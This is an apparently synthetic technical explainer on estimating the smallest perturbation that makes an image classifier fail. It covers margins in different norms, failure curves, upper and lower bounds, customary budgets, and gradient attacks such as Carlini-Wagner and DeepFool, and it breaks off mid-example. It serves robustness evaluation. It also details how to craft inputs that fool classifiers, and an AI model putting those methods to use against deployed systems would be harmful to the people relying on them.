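# Measuring the smallest perturbation that makes an image classifier fail

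## The smallest change that flips a classifier, and the failure curve

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda", "truck" or the digit 7. Classifiers that score very well on ordinary test pictures still make mistakes when someone alters those pictures in a well-chosen direction, and the change can be too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. The smallest change that makes the classifier fail is the picture's minimal perturbation, and its size is the picture's margin, the distance to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. Margins vary between pictures and between classifiers. The margins for a whole test set give the share of pictures that fail at each size of change, which ordinary accuracy does not measure. Computing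 exact margins is usually infeasible for large networks, so most published figures are estimates, and it matters a good deal whether they are too high or too low.

### Scores, boundaries and sizes

Each handwritten digit in the MNIST data set is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as a list of 784 numbers. Dividing each number by 255 puts it between 0 and 1. The network takes the scaled list x and computes one score, called a logit, for each of the C classes, written f_1(x) to f_C(x). It predicts the class with the largest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the largest logit, and the predicted label changes from one side to the other.

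For an image x with true label y, the logit margin is the logit f_y(x) minus the largest other logit. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same difference with the sign reversed and calls it the "logit margin violation". The name can be confusing because a logit margin is a difference in scores, not a distance. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin ten times larger but leaves every label unchanged, so the smallest perturbation that changes the label stays the same size.

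Four measures of a perturbation's size are in common use. For example, a perturbation that raises one pixel by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone has an ℓ0 size of 2, the number of values it changes. Its ℓ1 size is 0.7, the sum of the absolute changes. Its ℓ2 size is 0.5, the Euclidean length, and its ℓ∞ size is 0.4, the largest absolute change. People call all four norms, although ℓ0 is not strictly one, because doubling a perturbation does not double its ℓ0 size. The size of a perturbation δ is usually written ‖δ‖_p, where p is 0, 1, 2 or ∞.

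### The minimal perturbation as a constrained minimisation

Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, a conference paper of 2021, write the problem like this:

minimise ‖δ‖_p, subject to f_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x + δ) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

Here d is the number of pixel values. The condition on the logits is met when the classifier assigns any wrong label. The condition on the range keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is a valid image. If the classifier already mislabels x, then δ = 0 satisfies both conditions and the margin is zero.

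A smallest δ may not exist, because the logits tie exactly on the boundary and the strict inequality fails there. The sizes of the perturbations that flip the classifier can then approach a limit without reaching it. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by defining the margin as an infimum. In practice, a search steps slightly past the boundary, and the difference is negligible.

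The problem has two early sources with different aims. One, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, though the work dates from 2013), came from computer security. As an illustration, Biggio and colleagues altered an MNIST "3" until a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s labelled it a "7". They kept every pixel between 0 and 1 and limited the total grey-level change to 5,000, about 2.5% of the maximum possible for 784 pixels. They did not look for the smallest change. They reasoned that a sample that only just crosses the boundary will fail as soon as the defender shifts the threshold slightly, so an attacker does better to use the whole permitted change and move the sample well inside the wrong class. Someone measuring the classifier instead wants the sample that only just crosses.

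Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) sought that sample in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the ℓ2-smallest change, within the pixel range, that moves a picture to a chosen label. They called finding the exact answer a hard problem, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the chosen label, searching over the weight. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 1.64% test error, the average change needed to reduce accuracy to 0% was 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, or an ℓ2 length of about 1.6). The figure was 0.14 for a linear classifier regularised so heavily that it got 20% of the test digits wrong. The far more accurate model had the smaller margins, a first hint that accuracy and margin are separate properties.

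*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), like much of the literature, credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing such perturbations empirically. This credit is fair for deep networks, but Biggio and colleagues had already attacked small neural networks with a single hidden layer.

### The linear case, where a formula exists

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, which early readers often took for a defect of deep networks. The margin of a linear classifier has an exact formula.

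A linear classifier with two classes computes the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel, and answers according to the sign. Adding δ to the picture moves the score by w·δ. To flip the answer, that movement has to cancel the whole score, so |w·δ| must reach |w·x + b|. Hölder's inequality caps what a perturbation of a given size can do: |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where q is the partner of p with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some δ always attains the cap. It follows that

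margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

and ‖w‖_q carries the name dual norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's, as Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, spell out. With w = (3, 4) and a score of 10, the formula gives:

| Norm for the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Margin | A perturbation that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
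| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−10/7, −10/7) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |

Each perturbation lowers the score by exactly 10. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation runs along w, perpendicular to the boundary. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation changes every value by the same amount, because the norm depends only on the largest change. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes only the value with the largest weight. The formula doesn't cover the ℓ0 margin, but that margin is 1 because changing either value alone is enough.

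The formula ignores the limits on pixel values. If the two values in this example were pixels between 0 and 1, each could fall by at most 1, so the score could fall by at most 7 and no perturbation would flip the answer. These limits can only increase the distance, so for real pictures the formula gives a lower bound on the margin. The bound is exact whenever some perturbation that attains it keeps every pixel within the range.

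The same arithmetic shows how margins get so small. Suppose there are 784 weights, all of size 1, and the score is again 10. The ℓ∞ margin is then 10/784, or about 0.013, which is about three grey levels out of 255. Changing one pixel by that amount barely affects the score, but changing all 784 in the right direction shifts it by 10.

With more than two classes, the boundary around a picture consists of several flat faces, one for each rival class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the distance to each face as the gap between the predicted class's logit and the rival's, divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The margin is the smallest of these distances. The nearest face may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. For example, a rival that trails by 2 logits with a weight difference of norm 1 is at distance 2, while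 a rival that trails by 3 with a weight difference of norm 3 is at distance 1.

### Why deep networks have no such formula

In a deep network, the region that shares a picture's label is no longer bounded only by flat faces, so checking every face fails and the nearest boundary point has to be searched for. Because Pintor and colleagues' constraint function is non-convex, the search can settle at a point that is closer to the picture than the boundary points around it, even though a still closer one exists elsewhere.

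The smallest change is hard to find exactly even for the most common kind of network, which uses rectified linear units. These units pass a positive input through unchanged and output zero for a negative one. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear function and the formula applies. But the nearest boundary point may lie where some units have switched, and n units allow up to 2^n patterns of on and off. Bastani and colleagues wrote the exact problem as a system of linear constraints with an either/or for every unit, found it intractable in general, and searched only the linear region around the picture. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying properties of such networks is NP-hard, which makes an algorithm whose running time grows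 only polynomially with the size of the network unlikely.

### From margins to a failure curve

A margin describes one picture. To describe a classifier, take a test set of N pictures, choose a norm, and for each perturbation size ε count the pictures whose margin is at most ε:

F(ε) = (number of pictures with margin ≤ ε) / N

This is the failure curve, the cumulative distribution of the margins, which rises by 1/N at each margin. Bastani and colleagues call its value at a given ε the adversarial frequency, and Göpfert and colleagues call the whole function a robustness curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots the complement, 1 − F(ε), which is the robust accuracy, so readers should check whether a published curve shows failure or robust accuracy.

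Suppose ten test pictures have margins 0, 0.05, 0.11, 0.14, 0.20, 0.26, 0.31, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.92 in some norm. The classifier gets the first picture wrong without any perturbation.

| ε | Pictures that fail | Failure rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 6 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 8 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.92 | 10 | 100% | 0% |

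The curve starts at the ordinary error rate. It also shows how large a perturbation must be before a share q of the pictures fails. That size, ε_q, is the smallest ε at which the curve reaches q, which is the q-quantile of the margins. Half the pictures fail at 0.20, so ε_50% is 0.20, and ε_90% is 0.60. (The textbook median of ten numbers averages the middle two and would give 0.23, but with thousands of test pictures the two conventions give nearly the same value.) In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a quantity of this kind to choose a setting for a rival method, taking the smallest ε at which it made the classifier mislabel 90% of the data.

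Whether to count the picture that the classifier got wrong before any perturbation is a matter of convention. Leaving it out raises the median from 0.20 to 0.26, the median of the remaining nine margins. The difference can be large on a data set where the classifier makes many ordinary mistakes, and readers can't tell what "the median perturbation" means unless the paper states its convention. Göpfert and colleagues also define a "margin curve", which always starts at zero because it measures how far each picture is from any change in the classifier's original answer, whether or not that answer was right.

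Some papers report the average margin. For these ten pictures it is 0.304, a size at which 60% of them fail, and the single picture at 0.92 accounts for almost a third of the sum. An average also doesn't show how many pictures are very close to the boundary, which are the ones a user has most reason to worry about.

Two kinds of attack can produce the curve. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel each picture, so one run over the test set gives the failure rate at every ε, an advantage that Pintor and colleagues stress. A fixed-budget attack searches for any wrong label within a given ε, so each run gives one point on the curve. Biggio and colleagues used the slower fixed-budget method to draw an early curve for their main application, detecting malicious PDF files, where they measured a perturbation by the number of keywords added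 to the file. They plotted the share of malicious files that got past the detector against budgets from 0 to 50 keywords. Linear detectors missed nearly all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions.

### Which way the estimates err

A successful attack returns a perturbation that fools the classifier. The smallest such perturbation can be no larger, so the attack's distance is an upper bound on the margin. Using these upper bounds in place of the margins means that an imperfect attack can make the classifier look more robust than it is. The estimated failure curve lies on or below the true one, and the estimated ε_q is at least as large as the true ε_q.

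A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below some radius changes the label. This certified radius is at most the margin, so counting a picture as failed once ε reaches that radius errs in the opposite direction, overstating the failures and understating ε_q.

In the ten-picture example, suppose an attack returns 0, 0.05, 0.13, 0.14, 0.24, 0.26, 0.40, 0.45, 0.75 and 1.10, and a certificate covers exactly half of each true margin. At ε = 0.20, the attack finds 40% failures and the certificate allows for up to 70%, while the true rate is 50%. For ε_50%, the attack gives an upper bound of 0.24 and the certificate a lower bound of 0.10, while the true value is 0.20. Both times, the two results bound the true value. The attack alone would give only one bound, with no indication of how far away the other is.

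Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, use strong attacks to bound the true curve from below and openly treat the result as an approximation. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes that a failed attack means nobody has found an adversarial example yet, whereas a deterministic certificate rules one out.

The error can be large. On GoogLeNet, a network that sorts the photographs of the ImageNet collection, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report an average perturbation of 0.0019 of the picture's own length with their search, and 0.047 with a method that takes a single gradient step. The two estimates for the same network differ by a factor of about 25. The error also varies between classifiers, which is worse because it can reverse a comparison. In the PDF experiment, the neural networks at first looked much more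 robust than the other detectors. Biggio and colleagues traced this to the attack. The networks' score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so on most files the gradient descent stopped after a few steps. The search no longer got stuck when they added a term that pulled it towards regions full of legitimate files, which showed that the low failure rate had reflected the weakness of the search more than the robustness of the networks.

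### Two things that "failure rate" can mean

In a failure curve, the failure rate at ε is a share of pictures. A picture counts in full as soon as one perturbation of size ε or less fools the classifier, however rare such perturbations are. Another line of work keeps a single picture fixed, draws perturbations at random, and asks how often the classifier errs. Webb and colleagues define this probability of failure as

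P(s(X) ≥ 0), with s(x) = max_{j≠y} (f_j(x) − f_y(x))

where X is a randomly perturbed copy of the picture, for instance one that is uniform over all copies within distance ε. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, use the complement, the probability that the prediction stays correct, and call it probabilistic robustness.

The two quantities can differ greatly. In the earlier example, the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) has an ℓ2 margin of 2. If we ignore the pixel range and allow perturbations up to length 2.5, the failure curve counts the image as a failure. Yet only about 5% of the disc of radius 2.5 lies beyond the boundary, so a perturbation drawn uniformly from the disc rarely fools the classifier. In 784 dimensions, with the same margin and radius, the share beyond the boundary is less than one in 10^170. No feasible amount of random sampling would find a failure there,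 but a search along w finds one immediately.

Webb and colleagues find the margin unsatisfying for many purposes because it gives little information about how common the bad perturbations are. Their example is the network in an autonomous vehicle, which will almost certainly not be perfectly robust, so its maker needs to know whether the risk is low enough to accept. That argument is sound when perturbations arise by chance and we have a believable distribution for them. It is weak when an adversary picks the perturbation, because the adversary can deliberately choose the one bad perturbation in 10^170.

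The probability of failure under noise, averaged over a test set, is the classifier's error rate on noisy pictures. Because this is also a share of pictures, it tends to get confused with the share that adversarial changes can flip. Szegedy and colleagues give both kinds of number for MNIST. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% accuracy, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero.

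## Choosing the norm, the images and the target failure rate

The earlier example gave ten margins "in some norm", but a real measurement has to specify which norm. It also has to specify the images, how they are prepared for the classifier, and the failure rate that the headline figure refers to. Papers often cover these choices in a few lines of an appendix, yet a careless choice can change the answer severalfold.

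### What each norm allows

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, an attacker may change every value in the image by at most ε, which looks like faint noise. An ℓ0 limit caps how many values change but not how far they move, so the attacker can turn a few pixels from black to white, much as specks of dirt would. An ℓ1 limit tends to favour a few large changes, as in the linear example. The ℓ2 norm adds up squares, so one large change uses more of the limit than several small changes with the same total, but the attacker can still concentrate the change in a few values.

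The norm should suit the changes the classifier is likely to encounter. ℓ0 and ℓ1 suit local damage, and ℓ2 is convenient when the study also measures random noise. ℓ∞ is practical because its limit applies to each value separately, so it means the same thing at any resolution. As Göpfert and colleagues point out, the norm is often only a stand-in for what people notice. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) concludes that no norm is right for every application, and no later work has overturned that conclusion.

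Sizes in different norms are not interchangeable, but each limits the other. For a perturbation δ of a picture with d values,

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_∞

The right-hand inequality becomes an equality when every value changes by the same amount. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. Changing every value by 8/255 (eight grey levels) gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, while the usual ℓ2 budget for these images is 0.5. For an ImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of 6.1, while the usual budget is 3.0.

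Real attacks come close to this ceiling. *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2024) reports that a single-step gradient attack changed a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 in ℓ∞, 1.66 in ℓ2 and 91.9 in ℓ1. Changing every channel of every pixel by 0.03 would give 1.66 in ℓ2 and 92.2 in ℓ1.

The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows some changes that the ℓ∞ budget forbids, so it is not simply the stricter one. For example, an attacker can use all of it to move one value by 128 grey levels. The same inequality applies to margins, so a CIFAR-10 picture with an ℓ∞ margin of 8/255 could have an ℓ2 margin anywhere from 0.031 to 1.74.

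Some researchers instead choose the ℓ2 radius so that both sets of allowed perturbations have the same volume. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) uses the rule ε_2 = √(d/π) · ε_∞, which converts 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to 0.98. This rule is approximate, and matching the volumes exactly gives about 0.84. Both values are well above 0.5. An attack needs only one perturbation that causes an error, and the volume gives little information about where it lies, so two budgets with equal volume can still differ in how hard they are to withstand.

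A network's measured robustness can depend heavily on the norm. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) report results for a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained (trained on images that an attack has perturbed) with ℓ∞ perturbations. Its clean accuracy was 83.7%, and its robust accuracy was 48.1% at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 59.8% at 0.5 in ℓ2, but only 7.7% at 12 in ℓ1. Anyone who had tested it only in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 would have concluded that it was fairly robust.

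### Customary budgets

A minimum-norm attack doesn't require a perturbation budget in advance, but readers will compare the margins it finds with commonly used budgets. It therefore helps to know where those budgets come from.

| Data set | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 length if every value changes by that much | Usual ℓ2 budget | ℓ1 budgets in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 or 0.3 | 2.8 or 8.4 | 0.3 in some papers | |
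| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 2 to 12 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 2 or 3 | 10 to 255 |

The CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 and the ImageNet budget of 4/255 are the fixed settings of the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The ℓ2 budget on ImageNet is less standardized. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) trains a network at 3, while *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tests at 2. ℓ1 budgets are hardly standardized. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses budgets from 10 to 255 on ImageNet, depending on the model. The ℓ∞ budgets have barely changed, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses 4/255.

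Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier papers, but they do state the criterion that the true label should stay the same for every allowed perturbation. Risse and colleagues, who looked for an explanation in the literature, were therefore slightly too harsh in reporting that "no reasons for these choices are given". However, the criterion only sets an upper limit, so it would allow 5/255 on CIFAR-10 as well as 8/255. Croce and Hein mention a further condition for studies that combine norms: no set of allowed perturbations should contain another. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that permits any ℓ1 budget between 0.03 and 96, so it doesn't explain the choice of 12 either.

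*SORA* (2026) still uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for all but one data set because previous work used that value. For the exception, a set of greyscale tissue images, it lowers the budget to 3/255, arguing that larger changes might be visible or alter the true label.

The custom would matter less if papers reported results at many perturbation sizes. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single threshold, five at a handful, and five covered the range thoroughly.

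### Distances between the classes

The distances between pictures in the dataset give a less arbitrary scale for the budget. If two pictures with different labels are a distance D apart, the point halfway between them is D/2 from each. The classifier gives that point one label, which must be wrong for at least one of the two pictures. So for any classifier, at least one of the pictures has a margin of D/2 or less. If the budget is at least half the smallest distance between differently labelled pictures, no classifier can withstand every allowed perturbation on every picture.

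Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these distances in ℓ∞ in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They call a data set r-separated if any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each training picture and each test picture, they searched exhaustively for the nearest training picture with a different label. The table shows the smallest distances they found. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers only part of ImageNet's classes.

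| Data set | ε in their experiments | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

In every row ε is below half the distance, so it is possible for a classifier to satisfy the usual budgets on these images. How close ε comes to that limit varies a good deal, and on SVHN it reaches two thirds of it. Yang and colleagues summarise the separation as three to seven times the usual ε. That fits the first three rows, but the ratio for Restricted ImageNet is 36. Much of that comes from their very small ε, and at the more common 4/255 the ratio would be about 11.

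These minimums depend on cleaning the data. SVHN contains the same picture twice with different labels, which makes the smallest distance zero unless the duplicate is removed. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples, and they also describe a few duplicates and very noisy pictures in Restricted ImageNet.

Risse and colleagues made similar measurements in three norms, mostly on samples of 10,000 pictures. The smallest distance between classes in ℓ∞ ranged from 0.07 for German traffic signs to 0.88 for MNIST. For CIFAR-10 it was 0.27 in ℓ∞, 3.61 in ℓ2 and 130.77 in ℓ1. They conclude that a threshold has to suit the data set, since 0.3 in ℓ∞ is reasonable for MNIST but far too large for traffic signs. The distances in ℓ1 and ℓ2 depended mainly on the number of values per picture, whereas in ℓ∞ the data sets differed in more than scale.

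Their figure of about 0.25 for the point where every CIFAR-10 classifier must start to trade accuracy against robustness is too high, because it is roughly the full distance between classes. By the halfway argument, which is built into Yang and colleagues' definition, the conflict starts at half that distance, about 0.135. For traffic signs, half the distance is about 9/255, so the customary 8/255 would be just below the limit. The two groups' CIFAR-10 distances also differ, 0.27 against 0.212, as expected from the sample sizes, because more pictures mean more pairs and the smallest distance tends to shrink.

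The distances between classes limit how robust a classifier can be but don't predict the robustness of a trained one. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) rescaled versions of MNIST until their distances between classes matched those of smoothed versions. Networks trained on the smoothed digits were still less robust than those trained on the rescaled ones.

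### The target failure rate

A low target, say 1% or 5%, describes the weakest pictures, those that fail under the smallest perturbations. It suits security when the attacker can pick the picture, because one that fails easily may be enough. The weakest pictures can also cluster in particular classes. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely between classes, with "deer" dropping sharply under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. A low target is harder to estimate precisely, because it depends on few pictures. With 1,000 test pictures, the 1% point depends on the ten weakest, and another sample of the same size could easily have six or fourteen that fail at or below that perturbation size.

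The 50% target, which gives the median margin, is the usual summary and the steadiest, because a few extreme margins hardly affect it. If an attack fails on the most robust tenth of the images, the median doesn't change, but the mean is no longer finite.

A target failure rate near 100% mainly tests the attack. With pixels between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets an attacker replace any picture with any other, so every picture must fail unless the classifier gives them all the same label. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test pictures in each of ten classes, at least 90% must fail. If a measured curve levels off below 90%, the attack has missed perturbations that exist. ε_100% describes the classifier poorly because it is the margin of a single picture.

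These targets are useful only above the clean error rate. The failure curve starts at that rate, so if the rate is already q or more, ε_q is zero. Croce and Hein's network has a clean error of 16.3%, so its ε_10% is 0 regardless of its margins on the images it classifies correctly.

Even the median can have this problem. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list an ImageNet network with 52.92% clean accuracy on 5,000 pictures. It gets 2,354 of them wrong without any perturbation, so the median over all 5,000 depends on the 146 pictures with the smallest margins among the 2,646 it gets right. For those 2,646 alone, the median margin is at most 4/255, since AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, flips about 1,380 of them at that size. Both medians are legitimate, but using the second to compare classifiers means testing them on different pictures, because each gets a different subset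 right. Reporting the clean error next to ε_q avoids most of the confusion.

### Settings that change the answer unnoticed

Pixel scale is the easiest setting to get wrong. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) notes that some networks take inputs between 0 and 1, and others between −1 and 1 or −3 and 3. On the scale from −1 to 1, a budget of 8/255 is only four grey levels.

Normalisation causes the same error, but it is harder to notice. Many programs subtract each colour channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which for ImageNet is about 0.225. An attack that applies 4/255 to the normalised values changes the picture by less than one grey level, so the classifier looks far more robust than it is. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) defines its budgets on raw pixels and converts them for models with standardised inputs. Making normalisation the classifier's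 first layer is simpler. It is also safer for ℓ2, because no single converted radius is exact when the channels have different standard deviations.

Resizing an image changes the ℓ2 size of a perturbation. The same change per value is 3.5 times larger in ℓ2 at 224 by 224 pixels than at 64 by 64. RobustBench accepts models with different resolutions and cropping and treats preprocessing as part of the model's design, which works for ℓ∞ but would need more care for ℓ2. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that attacks worked less well once the target classifier's own resizing and cropping were in place, so leaving these steps out can overstate the classifier's weakness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues saw clean accuracy shift by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images in 5,000, between software versions, probably because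 of small differences in resizing.

Attacks usually return fractional grey levels, while an ordinary image file stores whole ones. Rounding moves each value by up to half a level, which typically adds up to an ℓ2 change of about 0.06 for a CIFAR-10 picture. That can undo a minimal perturbation, which by design only just crosses the decision boundary. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tried coarser rounding, to eight levels per value, as a defence. If the question concerns image files, a failure should count only if the classifier also fails on the rounded picture. Tiny numerical differences can also inflate an ℓ0 count. Puccetti and colleagues list an attack that is designed to alter only selected values and makes a total change of just 3.0, but has an ℓ0 size of 3,072, which is every value in the picture, probably because of conversion error.

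The size of the image sample and how it is selected both affect the measurement. Near a 50% failure rate, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 images and 0.7 with 5,000. RobustBench uses 5,000 randomly selected ImageNet images and publishes their identifiers so that everyone can test on the same ones. Removing classes also affects the measurement, because taking rival labels away from a classifier can never reduce its margins.

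An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, which may not be the nearest. In the earlier example with rivals at distances 2 and 1, a search aimed at the farther rival would return 2, although the margin is 1. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) uses targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet classes, and the classifiers would score worse if any wrong label counted. Scionis and colleagues note that targeting is harmless as a search technique, provided that the search records any misclassification found along the way.

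## Gradient-based searches for the smallest perturbation

Once the norm, the pictures and the failure rate are chosen, the remaining step is to solve the minimisation for each picture. The usual tool is the gradient, which measures how fast a score changes with each pixel value. A forward pass yields the logits and a backward pass yields the gradient, so one step of a search typically takes two queries. The attacker needs the network's weights.

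A gradient describes the network only near the current point, so the search has to go in steps. It must also push the picture across the decision boundary while keeping the change small, and these two goals conflict. The methods differ mostly in how they balance them. Below, m(δ) is the logit margin of the perturbed picture, f_y(x + δ) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x + δ), and the aim is to find the shortest δ that makes m(δ) negative.

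### Penalty methods

The weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues minimised was

c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with every pixel kept between 0 and 1

where t is the wrong label they were aiming for and the loss is small when the network assigns that label. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients, and repeated the minimisation for different values of c. Their text asks for the smallest c that succeeds. That looks like a slip, since a larger c makes distance more expensive, and the shortest perturbation therefore belongs to the largest c that still succeeds. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, which for a neural network it generally isn't.

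Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved the constant to the other term. Written for any wrong label, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖_2² + c·max(m(δ), 0)

The second term is zero once the classifier errs, leaving only the distance. The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and a score of 10 illustrates the effect of c. Moving a distance s along the shortest route lowers the score by 5s, so the objective is s² + c·max(10 − 5s, 0). For c below 0.8, the minimum lies at s = 2.5c, which is short of the boundary. With c = 0.4, for example, the search stops at s = 1, halfway to the boundary. For c of 0.8 or more, the minimum lies at s = 2, which is exactly the margin.

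An overly large c does no harm in this example, but it does in a deep network. The first steps then go in the direction that lowers the logit term fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the search can end at a point on the boundary that is farther from the original image than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. On MNIST, the resulting perturbation was in 70% of cases within 5% of the best they could get with any c, and in 98% of cases within 30%.

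They also tried seven loss functions, and the worst gave perturbations about three times as long as the best. Losses built on the network's probabilities did badly because a confident network's probabilities hardly change near the original picture. For one such loss, the average gradient was about 2^−20 near the original and 2^−1 at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. Differences between logits change at a much steadier rate, which is why most later attacks use them.

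The attack keeps each pixel in the valid range by searching over a new variable v and setting the pixel to ½(tanh v + 1). This value is between 0 and 1 for any v, so an ordinary optimiser can run without clipping.

This search takes a lot of computation. Twenty values of c with 10,000 iterations each come to 200,000 iterations, or 400,000 queries, for one picture and one target label. Most of those iterations improve the result only slightly, since the optimiser usually came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 iterations. But cutting too many can make the attack miss much smaller perturbations. Pintor and colleagues allowed nine values of c and at most 250 iterations each, and on an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks they got a median ℓ2 perturbation of 4.22. Four other attacks with similar budgets got medians between 1.23 and 1.71. A reader who saw only the first figure would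 think the network was about three times as robust as it is.

The attack needs changes for the other norms. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent reduces that change until another becomes the largest, and the search swings back and forth between the two. To avoid this, Carlini and Wagner penalise the total amount by which changes exceed a limit, and lower the limit by 10% whenever every change fits under it. For ℓ0 they run the ℓ2 attack, multiply each pixel's change by its gradient to see how much it contributed, freeze the pixel that contributed least, and repeat until the ℓ2 attack fails. Because their perturbations are small enough for rounding to matter, they also round the result to whole grey levels. Where rounding undoes the misclassification, they restore it by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their tests.

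### Stepping to the linearised boundary

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, drops the constant c altogether. It treats the network as linear around the current point and uses the exact formula for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights. With two classes, the step is

−m / ‖∇m‖_2² · ∇m

and its length is m / ‖∇m‖_2, the distance to the boundary if the network really were linear. With more classes, the attack computes this distance for every rival class and steps towards the nearest. In ℓ∞ every value moves by m / ‖∇m‖_1, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The network isn't linear, so the attack repeats the step from the new point until the label changes, and finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure that it crosses.

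This usually takes fewer than three iterations, though each needs a gradient for every class. On one CIFAR-10 network DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per picture and the method of Szegedy and colleagues more than 50, and the average perturbations were almost equal, at 0.023 and 0.024 of the picture's length. It would be natural to take that agreement as a sign that both were close to the truth. Yet a year later, on another CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner found a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 0.17 where DeepFool gave 0.85. (They attacked all nine wrong labels and kept the nearest result, which costs more but is a fair way to look for the minimum.)

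A small example shows how DeepFool can go wrong. Suppose the picture has two values, we ignore the pixel range, and the logit margin after a change of (a, b) is

m = 2 − b − a²

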